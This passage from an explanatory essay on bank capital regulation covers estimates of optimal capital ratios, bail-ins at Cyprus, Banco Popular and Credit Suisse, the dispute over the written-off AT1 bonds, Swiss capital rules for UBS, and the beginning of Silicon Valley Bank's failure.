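When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the Bank of England cut the countercyclical buffer to zero, and banks kept lending. The Bank also reports in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that lenders were much less willing to use the buffers that regulators had not formally released, because they feared the reaction of investors and rating agencies and disliked the limits on payouts. This reluctance makes those buffers less useful to borrowers in a slump.

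The thin bank from the first section would pass under the new rules. Its risk-weighted assets were 50, so it needs 3.50 of common equity, and it has 5. Its leverage ratio of 5 percent also exceeds the 3 percent minimum. Basel III raised required equity several times over, but from a very low starting point.

### Estimates of the best level

To find the best capital requirement, economists compare the crisis damage it would prevent with the output lost because loans cost more. In *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), the Basel Committee estimated that a country has a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, or a 4 to 5 percent chance each year. The median study put the total cost of a crisis at about 60 percent of one year's output, so cutting the yearly chance by 1 percentage point would be worth 0.6 percent of output each year.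 Each extra percentage point of capital would raise loan rates by 0.13 percentage points and reduce output by 0.09 percent.

*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, a 2020 literature review, reports that in the Committee's calibration, raising the capital ratio from 7 to 15 percent cuts the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6 to 0.3 percent. That reduction is worth about 2.6 percent of output a year and costs about 0.7 percent. The Committee declined to name a best capital ratio.

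| Study | Method | Capital, percent of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 2010 | Chance of a crisis times its cost, against dearer loans | None named; benefits exceed costs well above 7 |
| Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano, 2011 | Falls in national income over almost 200 years, as a guide to bank losses | 16–20 |
| Dell’Ariccia, Dagher and colleagues, 2016 | Bad loans in past crises | 15–23 |
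| Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish, 2019 | Basel method with US data, allowing for other reforms | 13–26 |
| Minneapolis Fed, 2016–17 | Chance of a bailout within a century | 23.5, then up to 38 |

In *Optimal bank capital*, Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano estimated that doubling banks' equity would raise their average funding cost by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. They assumed that a collapse in national income would reduce the value of banks' assets in proportion, and asked how much equity banks would have needed to stay solvent through the collapses on record.

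Dell'Ariccia, Dagher and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund asked the narrower question of how much capital would have absorbed banks' losses in past crises. They describe their method in *A New Look at Bank Capital* (2016), a post on the Oxford Law Blogs. They took the share of loans that went bad in each crisis and assumed that banks lost half the value of those loans, so if 30 percent of loans went bad, banks lost 15 percent of the value of all their loans. They found that capital of 15 to 23 percent would have spared creditors and taxpayers in most past crises in rich countries, and that more capital would have helped only in a few extreme ones. The calculation measures losses but not the cost of avoiding them, so the slides in which they present it, *Benefits and Costs of Bank Capital*, do not show that this range is the best one.

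Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, proposed the most drastic version in November 2016. *The Minneapolis Plan to End Too Big to Fail* would make the largest US banks raise common equity to 23.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, or about 15 percent of all assets. The Minneapolis Fed estimated that reforms since 2008 had cut the chance of a bailout within a hundred years from 84 to 67 percent, and that this step would cut it to 39 percent. The requirement would then keep rising, up to 38 percent, for any bank that the Treasury secretary did not certify as no longer a threat to the financial system. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the final plan estimates a 9 percent chance of a bailout at that maximum. American Banker's *Kashkari's Plan to End TBTF Comes at High Price* reported that the plan would cost nearly four times as much as the existing reforms.

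Those chances equal about 1.8 percent a year before the reforms and 1.1 percent after them. The Basel Committee's figure of 4 to 5 percent a year would make a crisis within a century almost certain. A bailout and a crisis are not quite the same event, but the Minneapolis Fed arrived at a much higher capital level than the Committee while assuming that disasters were much rarer.

### Why the estimates differ

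The estimates differ mostly because the studies assume different costs of a crisis. In the Basel figures, one more point of capital costs 0.09 percent of output. When a crisis costs 60 percent of a year's output, the extra point is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.15 percentage points. The required cut is 0.45 percentage points if output recovers fully and the crisis costs only 20 percent, and 0.09 if output never recovers and the crisis costs 100 percent. Each additional point of capital reduces the chance of a crisis by less than the one before, so a small change in the assumed cost of crises changes the estimated best capital requirement a lot.

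The cost of higher capital requirements also depends on the return shareholders require. If they require 10 percentage points more than lenders, a bank with 100 of assets that replaces 1 of debt with 1 of equity pays 0.10 more a year, provided nothing else changes. But the extra equity makes both shares and debt safer, so investors may accept lower returns. If this offsets half the added cost, the bank pays only 0.05 more. Economists call the fraction of the cost that is offset the Modigliani-Miller offset. The Basel Committee assumed there was none, keeping shareholders' return at about 15 percent however safe banks became. With a return of 10 percent, its estimate of the increase in loan rates falls from 0.13 to 0.07 percentage points.

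Nobody can measure precisely how much investors' required return falls when a bank funds itself with more equity. Share prices move so much, Admati and colleagues note, that estimating expected yearly returns to within a few percentage points would take hundreds of years of data. Kostas Tsatsaronis and Jing Yang (2012) found that investors want higher returns from banks that borrow more. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler (2013) found that safer bank shares had returned more than their risk would justify, so extra equity might cost more than the Modigliani-Miller theorem implies.

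Studies also differ in how effective they assume other reforms will be. A crisis does less damage if authorities can close a large bank in an orderly way and impose losses on its bondholders. For this reason, the Bank of England in 2015 took about 5 percentage points off its estimate of the best capital level, equal to £95 billion for British banks at their size then. *An Empirical Economic Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, by Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish at the Federal Reserve, makes a similar adjustment and still puts the best level between just over 13 and 26 percent.

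### Dearer loans

*Fixing What Ain't Broken*, a paper from the Financial Services Forum, the lobby for the largest US banks, lists seven studies in which one more percentage point of capital raises loan rates by 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points, at a cost to the American economy of $19 billion to $42 billion a year. That is modest for one point, but the Minneapolis Plan proposed about ten. At 0.06 each, ten points would add 0.6 percentage points to loan rates, or $1,800 a year on a $300,000 business loan. The true figure is much lower if the Modigliani-Miller offset is large, meaning that investors accept much lower returns as more capital makes a bank safer.

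Studies of actual increases in capital requirements are better evidence than models. In 2015 US regulators raised the risk weight on certain commercial construction loans from 100 to 150 percent. David Glancy and Robert Kurtzman found that interest rates on those loans rose by about 0.4 percentage points compared with similar loans, or 0.085 points for each additional point of required capital. That is at the top of the bank lobby's estimates. But the change affected only one type of loan, and banks could make other loans instead, so a general increase might have a different effect.

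In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their core capital to 9 percent of risk-weighted assets by mid-2012. Because the target was a ratio, banks could meet it by shrinking. Reint Gropp and colleagues (2019) compared these banks with similar ones that were not subject to the order. The banks reached the target by cutting lending and issued hardly any shares, as debt overhang predicts, and the companies that depended on them invested less and grew more slowly.

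For many years before the crisis, British supervisors set a separate capital requirement for each bank, so researchers can see how individual banks responded when their requirements rose. Jonathan Bridges and colleagues (2014) found that a bank's lending growth fell in the year after an increase, most of all for commercial property, and mostly recovered within three years. Raising requirements does more harm in a slump, when banks can't build equity from profits, than in ordinary years. Profits can provide a lot of equity. In the three years to 2025, the largest British banks paid shareholders about £90 billion that they could have kept as equity.

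Spain's experience shows that capital built up before a crisis can sustain lending during it. From 2000 its banks had to set money aside in good years against losses they had not yet suffered. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) found that after the crisis began, a bank with 1 percentage point more of this buffer lent 9 percentage points more to the same companies. Those companies kept more of their workers and were more likely to survive. Opponents of higher requirements mostly count the cost to borrowers in normal times and leave out this gain.

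### Lending outside the banks

Higher requirements could also push lending to firms that the rules don't cover. Admati and colleagues answer that the dangerous lenders of 2007 were mostly shell companies that banks had set up and guaranteed, so regulators could have stopped them by enforcing existing rules. Their argument is right about 2007, but it doesn't address lenders that no bank set up or guaranteed.

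Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) found that when British supervisors raised banks' capital requirements between 1998 and 2007, the affected banks lent less. British branches of foreign banks, which were regulated in their home countries, lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction. Some of the rest may have gone to lenders the study did not cover.

Moving lending from banks to non-banks does the most harm if the new lenders rely on runnable liabilities, as the investment banks did in 2008. The Minneapolis Fed therefore proposed taxing the borrowing of large non-bank lenders, so that a firm could not avoid the cost of equity by giving up its banking license. The tax resembles Cochrane's proposed tax on short-term debt, but it covers debt of every maturity.

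### Crises and recoveries

The most serious empirical challenge comes from *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021). It uses bank balance sheets from 17 countries since 1870 and finds no association between higher capital ratios and a lower risk of a banking crisis. An earlier version, from 2017, reported that the ratio of loans to deposits and the share of funding from sources other than deposits did give some warning. If the finding on capital is right, the Basel Committee's central assumption, that more capital makes crises rarer, fails over the longest period with records.

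Capital may still protect banks. Banks may raise more equity, or regulators may demand it, when lending looks dangerous, and that would hide any protective effect. National averages also hide the weak banks where trouble starts. Correia and colleagues found that falling equity helps to predict which banks will fail, and the leverage ratio helped to do so in 2008. Since the Second World War, most countries' ratios have stayed below 10 percent of assets, so the modern data contain no test of the 15 percent that the Minneapolis Fed wanted. Some ratios were that high in earlier decades, but those banks operated mostly without deposit insurance.

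Jordà and colleagues also found that countries with better-capitalized banks recovered faster, because lending resumed sooner. A bank with less capital has to shrink more after a loss. If a bank with 100 of assets and 5 of equity loses 1, it has 99 of assets and 4 of equity, and it must sell 19 of loans to get back to 5 percent. A bank that started with 20 of equity has to sell only 4 to get back to 20 percent.

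Higher capital requirements could still be worthwhile if they made crises milder, even if they did not make them rarer. The Basel Committee had only ten crises with which to test whether capital makes them milder, found a weak link, and left it out of its calculation. If the chance of a crisis is 4.5 percent a year and each one costs 60 percent of a year's output, crises cost an average of 2.7 percent of output a year. If ten more points of capital made each crisis a third less costly, the gain would be 0.9 percent of output a year, about what those ten points would cost by the Committee's own high estimate. Any Modigliani-Miller offset would make the gain larger than the cost. The one-third reduction is only an assumption, because nobody has yet established how much milder capital makes crises.

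### The Bank of England's review, 2025

In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the British banking system from about 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Committee thinks 11 percent is best and adds 2 percentage points to cover risks that the weights miss. Its staff had reviewed more than 70 studies published since 2015. Fourteen of them estimated a best level, and none of those estimates was lower than the Committee's.

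The studies that put the best level close to the Committee's mostly use models of the whole economy. Those models handle rare disasters poorly, and several assume that output recovers fully after a crisis. Estimates based on historical crises are higher, reaching 16–31 percent for the euro area and 25–60 percent for Sweden, whose banks are very large for its economy. In *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area* (2021), Soederhuizen, Kramer and colleagues found lower figures for countries with stable economies and banks that raise money easily. Money and Banking's *Setting Bank Capital Requirements* (2020) also favored requirements much higher than the current rules, with a leverage ratio of 10 to 15 percent or more.

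Much of the Bank's new evidence supports more capital. Recent studies find that crises reduce output for decades. The Modigliani-Miller offset may be larger than the Bank assumed in 2015, and the gap between the returns that shareholders and lenders require from British banks has probably narrowed. Other changes support less capital, as British households and companies owe less than they did and banks lend more carefully. The Committee based the cut mainly on better measurement of risk and on changes in the banks themselves, including the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system.

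The Committee also noted that banks' average risk weights had fallen by 7.5 percentage points since 2016, which had already reduced the capital that a 14 percent ratio requires by about £60 billion. At three of the seven largest British banks, the leverage ratio now requires more capital than the risk-weighted rules do. In response, the Committee promised to review how it applies the leverage ratio, starting with the buffers on top of it. If the risk weights have become too low, relaxing the leverage ratio would weaken the rule that limits the resulting shortfall in capital.

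The Bank still estimates that today's requirements, compared with those before 2008, are worth £15 billion a year to Britain, or more than £500 per household. It warns that cutting them much below 13 percent could greatly reduce output. In January 2024 Admati called it misleading to suggest that banks had enough equity, and American regulators have since been lowering their own requirements. The British benchmark still includes the 2015 discount of about 5 percentage points, which is justified only if the authorities can close a large bank and make its bondholders bear losses.

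## Making bondholders bear losses, 2010 to 2026

In 2008 governments could either let a large failing bank go bankrupt, as happened with Lehman Brothers, or rescue it and protect its lenders along with its customers. After the crisis, lawmakers adopted a third option, the bail-in, to keep the bank open while making its lenders bear losses. In a bail-in, an authority writes down the bank's debt or turns it into shares.

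### A bail-in step by step

Suppose the bond bank from the first section, with 12 of long-term bonds and 8 of equity, loses 15 on its loans. On a Friday evening the authority takes control and cancels the old shares, which absorbs 8 of the loss. It then cancels 7 of the bonds to absorb the rest. The bank now has no equity, so the authority turns the remaining 5 of bonds into new shares, and the former bondholders own the bank when it opens on Monday.

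| | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Long-term bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −7 | 5 |

The bondholders have swapped a claim of 12 for shares worth 5, or about 42 cents on the dollar. They could easily have done worse if the bank had closed. If a receiver had collected only 75 for the loans, the bondholders would have received nothing and the depositors would have been 5 short.

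Nobody knows the exact loss on the Friday evening, which is a good reason to turn all the bonds into shares at once. If the loans later prove to be worth 82 instead of 85, the new shares are worth 2 instead of 5, and the deposits are still safe. Once losses pass 20, no bonds are left and depositors start to lose money. A bail-in brings in no cash, and depositors may keep withdrawing from a bank that has just nearly failed, so the bank will probably need central bank loans for a while.

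### The legal tools

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the FDIC take over any financial company whose bankruptcy would threaten the financial system. The Treasury secretary makes the decision after consulting the president. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep the business running, and if the company's assets don't cover the loan, other large financial firms have to pay the difference. No administration has used this power so far.

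In 2013 the FDIC described how it would use the power on a large banking group, a method called single point of entry. American banking groups have a parent company that owns the banks and other businesses. Suppose the bond bank's parent issued the 8 of shares and the 12 of bonds, then passed the money to the bank as 8 of equity and a loan of 12. When the bank loses 15, the parent forgives the loan, which leaves the bank with 5 of equity. Only the parent fails, and the FDIC moves the bank into a new company and gives the parent's bondholders shares in it. The bank's depositors and trading partners deal with the same bank as before, and there is no failed subsidiary for courts in other countries to dispute.

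The European Union passed its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive in 2014, and the bail-in rules took full effect in 2016. Shareholders and creditors must absorb losses worth at least 8 percent of a bank's total funding before an industry-financed resolution fund can help. The directive exempts insured deposits, up to €100,000, and ordinary bonds take losses before the larger deposits of households and small firms. At the thin bank, which has 5 of equity and no bonds, uninsured depositors would have to absorb the next 3. As an exception, the directive lets a government put capital into a solvent bank to prevent a serious disturbance to the economy.

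A bail-in is possible only if the bank has bonds that can absorb losses. In November 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the large economies, set a minimum for the capital and loss-absorbing debt of global systemically important banks. Since 2022 the two together have had to equal at least 18 percent of risk-weighted assets and 6.75 percent of total exposures. The thin bank has risk-weighted assets of 50, so it would need 9. It has 5 of equity and would have to issue 4 of bonds, plus more to leave room for the capital buffers. The bonds must have at least a year to run, so that their holders can't demand repayment in a panic, and must rank behind deposits. Banks that buy one another's loss-absorbing debt have to deduct large holdings from their own capital, since a bail-in would otherwise spread losses from bank to bank.

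Additional tier 1 bonds, or AT1 bonds, are meant to absorb losses earlier. They have no repayment date, and the bank can skip the interest. If common equity falls below a set share of risk-weighted assets, usually 5.125 or 7 percent, the bonds turn into shares or lose their value. The thin bank would reach a 7 percent trigger after a loss of 1.5. Holders can also lose the bonds if the authorities declare the bank no longer viable.

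### Cyprus, 2013

The two largest banks in Cyprus, Bank of Cyprus and Laiki, had lost heavily on Greek government bonds and on loans in Greece. They had funded themselves mostly with deposits, many from abroad, and had sold few bonds. The state had already put €1.8 billion into Laiki in 2012. By March 2013 the government could not borrow enough to rescue both banks, and the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund would lend no more than €10 billion.

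The first plan, announced on March 16, would have taxed deposits up to €100,000 at 6.75 percent and larger ones at 9.9 percent. Every euro country had promised to protect deposits up to the €100,000 limit. Parliament rejected the plan with no votes in favor. Under the second plan, insured depositors lost nothing. Laiki closed, and its uninsured depositors lost nearly everything above the limit. Bank of Cyprus turned 47.5 percent of its uninsured deposits into shares.

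The banks stayed shut for almost two weeks, and limits on moving money out of the country lasted until 2015. Laiki had borrowed about €9 billion in emergency central bank loans to pay depositors who left early. Because those loans were secured by collateral, the uninsured depositors who stayed bore losses that the earlier leavers had escaped, as the FDIC did in the first section's example.

### Spain and Italy, 2017

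Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, had bad property loans left over from the crisis. In the spring of 2017 depositors withdrew so much that on June 6 the European Central Bank declared the bank likely to fail. That night the Single Resolution Board, which handles large failing banks in the euro area, canceled the shares and the AT1 bonds and turned the next layer of junior bonds into new shares. It then sold all the new shares to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for €1. The junior bondholders lost about €2 billion in total. Popular's branches opened as usual the next morning, and neither depositors nor taxpayers lost anything.

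The Board had to act on a hurried valuation that put Popular's worth anywhere from about €1 billion to minus €8 billion. Santander took on that risk and raised €7 billion from its own shareholders to do so. Popular's failure is the best evidence that investors can bear losses without a wider panic, but that outcome depended on a strong buyer being ready to take the whole bank.

Two weeks later the same Board decided that two failing banks in northeastern Italy, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, were too small to need its powers. That left them to Italian insolvency law, which allowed state aid. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, bought their good assets for €1, and the government gave it €4.8 billion in cash and guarantees of up to €12 billion. Although the Board had not considered the banks important enough for the European rules, the government justified the aid by arguing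 that a plain liquidation would badly damage the regional economy. In July the government also put €5.4 billion into Monte dei Paschi di Siena, using the exception for solvent banks.

Italian banks had sold many of their bonds to their own customers, often as a kind of savings account. When such customers of four small banks suffered losses in late 2015, a pensioner who had lost his savings killed himself, and the public was outraged. Ministers had good reason to avoid imposing such losses again in 2017. Loss-absorbing debt protects taxpayers only if its owners can afford to lose the money, or if the government is willing to impose the losses anyway.

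### Credit Suisse, 2023

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, was one of the global systemically important banks that the authorities had written the new rules for. It had lost $5.5 billion in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and it had a long record of scandals and weak profits. In the last three months of 2022, rumors about its health spread on social media, and its deposits fell from CHF 371 billion to CHF 233 billion.

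On March 15, 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder said it would not put in more money. The share price fell by as much as 30 percent that day. The Swiss National Bank offered emergency loans, but customers kept leaving, and deposits dropped by another CHF 67 billion over the quarter. Central bank loans to Credit Suisse peaked at CHF 168 billion, partly covered by a federal guarantee. Yet at the end of 2022 the bank had reported common equity of 14.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, twice the level that would trigger a write-down of its AT1 bonds.

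The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had a bail-in plan ready that would have canceled the shares and turned the AT1 bonds and about CHF 57 billion of other loss-absorbing debt into equity. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, feared that a bail-in at a bank this size would set off an international crisis, and pressed for a sale to UBS, the country's largest bank. The Financial Stability Board later judged that the authorities could have carried out the bail-in plan.

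On Sunday, March 19, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion in its own shares, less than half of Credit Suisse's market value on the previous Friday. The government used emergency powers to skip the shareholder vote. It also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on Credit Suisse's assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. Holders of its other loss-absorbing debt, CHF 57 billion in total, lost nothing.

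Shareholders therefore received CHF 3 billion while the AT1 bondholders, who ranked ahead of them, received nothing. The bond contracts allowed this, because under their terms the bonds would lose their whole value in certain events, whatever happened to the shares. But many investors had assumed that shareholders would always lose first, and European authorities announced the next day that shareholders would do so in the EU.

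UBS gave up the federal guarantee in August 2023 without using it, and the government earned about CHF 200 million in fees. As in 2008, that profit does not account for the risk the public carried.

| | Shareholders | Junior bondholders | Senior bondholders | Uninsured depositors | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, 2013 | Lost nearly all | Lost nearly all | Lost heavily, but few existed | Lost heavily | €1.8 billion for Laiki in 2012 |
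| Banco Popular, 2017 | Lost all | Lost all | Paid | Paid | None |
| Vicenza and Veneto, 2017 | Lost all | Lost all, but small savers got most of it back | Paid | Paid | €4.8 billion, plus guarantees |
| Monte dei Paschi, 2017 | Kept a small stake | Received shares, with compensation for small savers | Paid | Paid | €5.4 billion |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Received CHF 3 billion | Lost all AT1 bonds | Paid | Paid | CHF 9 billion guarantee, plus guaranteed loans |

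### The dispute over the written-off bonds

About 3,000 investors appealed against FINMA's order. On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked it in a test case. According to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the contracts allowed a write-off only if the bank was short of capital, and Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. The state had supplied liquidity rather than capital. The court also found that no statute authorized the order and that the emergency decree behind it was unconstitutional.

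The ruling cites an email that Credit Suisse itself sent at 4:24 that Sunday afternoon, saying that its bond terms did not permit a write-down. But *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, a legal commentary on the website of a Swiss banking-law center (cdbf.ch), makes a strong case against the court's reasoning. Customers were leaving because they had lost confidence in the bank, and losing them would eventually have destroyed its equity too. UBS's board wanted a cushion of about CHF 25 billion, made up of the federal guarantee and the canceled bonds. Without the write-off, either the sale would have collapsed or the state would have had to guarantee more. However, this defense justifies the write-off by what the rescue needed, and investors had bought a contract with stated conditions.

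The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back. FINMA and UBS both appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025) reported that UBS had set aside no money in case it lost. Lindemann Law, a firm that represents bondholders, notes that the Supreme Court suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds are still worth nothing. Even a final victory might bring bondholders far less than CHF 16.5 billion, because the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value before that weekend, or about CHF 5 billion.

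The case was still pending in late October 2026. Other courts have mostly sided with the government. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders, ruling that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a market participant, as Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026) reported. The Swiss Supreme Court has since dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses. In the bonus case it ruled that the Administrative Court had read the law too narrowly, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bonus ruling is only a weak guide to the bond case, because Swiss banking law deals expressly with pay at rescued banks, and the Administrative Court found no comparable provision for bonds.

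### New capital rules for UBS

Switzerland now has one global bank, and no Swiss buyer is large enough to take it over. The Federal Council concluded that Credit Suisse's main weakness was how its Swiss parent bank funded its foreign subsidiaries. Under current rules, a Swiss parent bank needs common equity equal to only about 45 percent of the book value of its foreign subsidiaries and can borrow the rest.

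The Federal Department of Finance's *Implementation of too-big-to-fail measures* (2026) gives an example. If UBS's foreign subsidiaries lose $10 billion of their value, the parent's equity falls by the full $10 billion. Its requirement falls by only $4.5 billion, because it has $10 billion less of subsidiaries to back. The parent is then $5.5 billion short, and selling a subsidiary cheaply in a crisis would make the shortage worse. Credit Suisse could not shrink its way out of trouble for this reason. The same arithmetic gives the shortage under each proposal:

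| Common equity behind foreign subsidiaries | Proposed or adopted by | Shortage after a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Current rules | $5.5 billion |
| At least 50%, the rest in AT1 bonds | Committee of the upper house, September 2026 | Up to $5 billion |
| 90% | Upper house, September 2026 | $1 billion |
| 100% | Federal Council, April 2026 | None |

The government had considered AT1 bonds and rejected them because they did not absorb losses at Credit Suisse while the bank could still act for itself. Other loss-absorbing debt takes losses only once the authorities step in. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) estimates that full backing, with some smaller changes, would raise the parent's requirement by about $20 billion. UBS already has more equity than it needs, so it would have been only about $9 billion short at the start of 2026, with seven years to make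 up the difference. A much tougher motion, which the lower house passed in May 2023, would require a leverage ratio of at least 15 percent, the figure the twenty academics asked for in 2010.

One expert estimated that $10 billion of extra equity would cost UBS $320 million a year, and another estimated $560 million. The higher estimate assumes that investors would not accept lower returns from a safer bank, partly because lenders already count on the state to rescue it. If the estimates differed only in this assumption, the lower one would imply that lower returns offset about 40 percent of the cost, an effect known as the Modigliani-Miller offset.

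On September 23, 2026, the Swiss upper house voted 29 to 16 for a 90 percent capital requirement for foreign subsidiaries. UBS and several business groups had backed the committee's half-and-half plan. According to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026), the bank said that 90 percent was no compromise and would do lasting harm to its competitiveness. UBS puts the added requirement at about $16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). The bank could meet it by retaining profits or shrinking its foreign operations.

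A committee of the lower house also chose 90 percent on November 24, by a narrow majority according to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026). The Swiss Bankers Association immediately urged the full lower house to reject it. The government has shelved its plans to make AT1 bonds absorb losses earlier, preferring to wait for international changes, so the weakness in those bonds that Credit Suisse exposed remains.

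### Bonds or equity

Supporters of loss-absorbing debt say it protects taxpayers at a lower cost to banks than equity, partly because interest is tax-deductible. They also expect bondholders to watch the bank more carefully than shareholders do, because bondholders gain nothing extra if a gamble succeeds but lose money if it fails.

Some evidence suggests that investors take the threat of losses seriously. Schäfer, Schnabel and Weder di Mauro (2016) found that the cost of insuring European banks' debt against default rose after bail-ins, especially the one in Cyprus, and reacted less to new laws. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu estimated from market prices that investors thought a bailout of the largest US banks was much less likely after 2008 than before. Both results concern investors' expectations, which a single rescue could change.

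Admati and Hellwig regard these bonds as a poor substitute for equity, because equity absorbs losses without officials having to make a decision over a weekend, and without a trigger, a valuation or a lawsuit. After a loss of 15, the thick bank, which started with 20 of equity, has 85 of assets, 80 of deposits and 5 of equity, the same as the bond bank after its bail-in.

Even before that point, a loss of 7 leaves the thick bank with 13 of equity and the bond bank with 1. The bond bank's shareholders then have a strong incentive to gamble, since almost all further losses would fall on the bondholders. AT1 bonds are supposed to convert before this happens, but the trigger depends on reported capital, which is often the last measure to fall. Lengwiler, Rishabh and Watter (2026) agree that AT1 bonds, as now designed, often absorb losses only very late. Watter was one of UBS's lawyers in the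 bond case.

Critics also say that authorities back away from imposing losses, and the record since 2016 mostly supports them. The Board did impose losses on junior bondholders at Banco Popular, but it had a buyer for the bank. Italy found two ways around the European rules within a few weeks. Switzerland imposed no losses on tens of billions of francs of bonds that had been issued to absorb them. Officials had sound reasons for caution each time, and those reasons will be just as strong at the next failure, because nobody knows how other banks' lenders would react to a bail-in at a global bank.

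The low price of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds showed that bondholders had noticed the bank was in trouble. But they could not withdraw their money, and the bank did not need to sell new bonds that week, so the low price put little immediate pressure on its managers. Supervisors could have treated the price as a reason to intervene, but no rule required them to.

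## Silicon Valley Bank and the guarantee of all deposits, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed nine days before the Swiss rescue of Credit Suisse. It lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day, whereas Credit Suisse's customers left over about six months. More than half of SVB's assets were bonds, mostly government-backed, and its capital ratio was higher than the average for large American banks. But nearly all of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and depositors expected to lose money until the US government decided on the weekend after the failure to protect them.

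### Cheap deposits and long bonds

SVB served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. During the boom of 2020 and 2021, start-ups raised large sums and left the money at the bank. Its deposits grew from $65 billion in 2019 to $189 billion in 2021, according to the Economics Observatory's *Why did Silicon Valley Bank fail*.

The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised SVB, published a review of the failure that April. One chapter, the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, compares the bank with other American banks that had over $100 billion of assets, leaving out the very largest:

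| End of 2022 | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, share of assets | 35% | 58% |
| Securities, share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Securities classed as held to maturity | 78% | 42% |
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Common equity, share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

Most of the bonds classed as held to maturity were mortgage securities with ten years or more to run. They were very unlikely to default, but their price depended heavily on interest rates. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a rise of 1 percentage point in market rates would cut their value by about 6 percent. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by almost 4.5 points in the year to March 2023.

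SVB had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with this by assuming that depositors would stay longer, which made the risk look smaller without changing what the bank owned. Between March and July they also removed the bank's hedges against rising rates, because they were more worried about rates falling.

The Stanford economist Amit Seru gives a rough estimate of SVB's loss from rising interest rates. The bank had about $200 billion of assets with an average duration of 3.8 years, so a 3-point rise in longer-term rates cost it 200 × 3.8 × 0.03, or about $23 billion. Its debts also lost a little value, which saved it about $2 billion. The net loss of $21 billion was larger than its $15 billion of equity, so the bank was insolvent at market prices.

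### Losses that capital rules ignored

A bank that says it will keep a bond until it is repaid can record it at roughly what it paid. If the bank might sell the bond sooner, it classifies it as available for sale and records it at the market price. But US regulators let most banks choose to leave gains and losses on these available-for-sale bonds out of their regulatory capital, and SVB did so.

Suppose the thin bank has put 40 of its 100 into ten-year government bonds that pay 2 percent a year. Market rates rise to 4 percent, so buyers will pay only about 84 cents on the dollar for them. The bonds are now worth 33.5, and the loss of 6.5 is larger than the bank's 5 of equity. Leaving tax aside, the bank could report three different results:

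| How the bank treats the bonds | Equity in its accounts | Capital that regulators count |
|---|---|---|
| Held to maturity | 5 | 5 |
| Available for sale, losses left out of capital | −1.5 | 5 |
| Available for sale, losses counted | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If a bank sells some of its held-to-maturity bonds, it generally has to record all the others at market prices too. The thin bank's accounts would then show that it was insolvent. SVB therefore could not sell a few of these bonds to pay depositors without recording the losses on the rest.

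Before 2019, a bank with SVB's foreign business would have had to count losses on available-for-sale bonds in its capital. The Federal Reserve calculated that this would have reduced SVB's capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the required 7 percent. The loss on held-to-maturity bonds was much larger, about $15 billion according to *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024). Counting that loss as well, with the same tax relief, would have left a ratio of about 0.6 percent. A rule proposed in 2023 would have required all banks with over $100 billion of assets to count losses on available-for-sale bonds, but not on held-to-maturity bonds.

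### The run

By early 2023, start-ups were raising less money and spending what they had, so SVB's deposits were falling. On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. The same day, Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said it would close.

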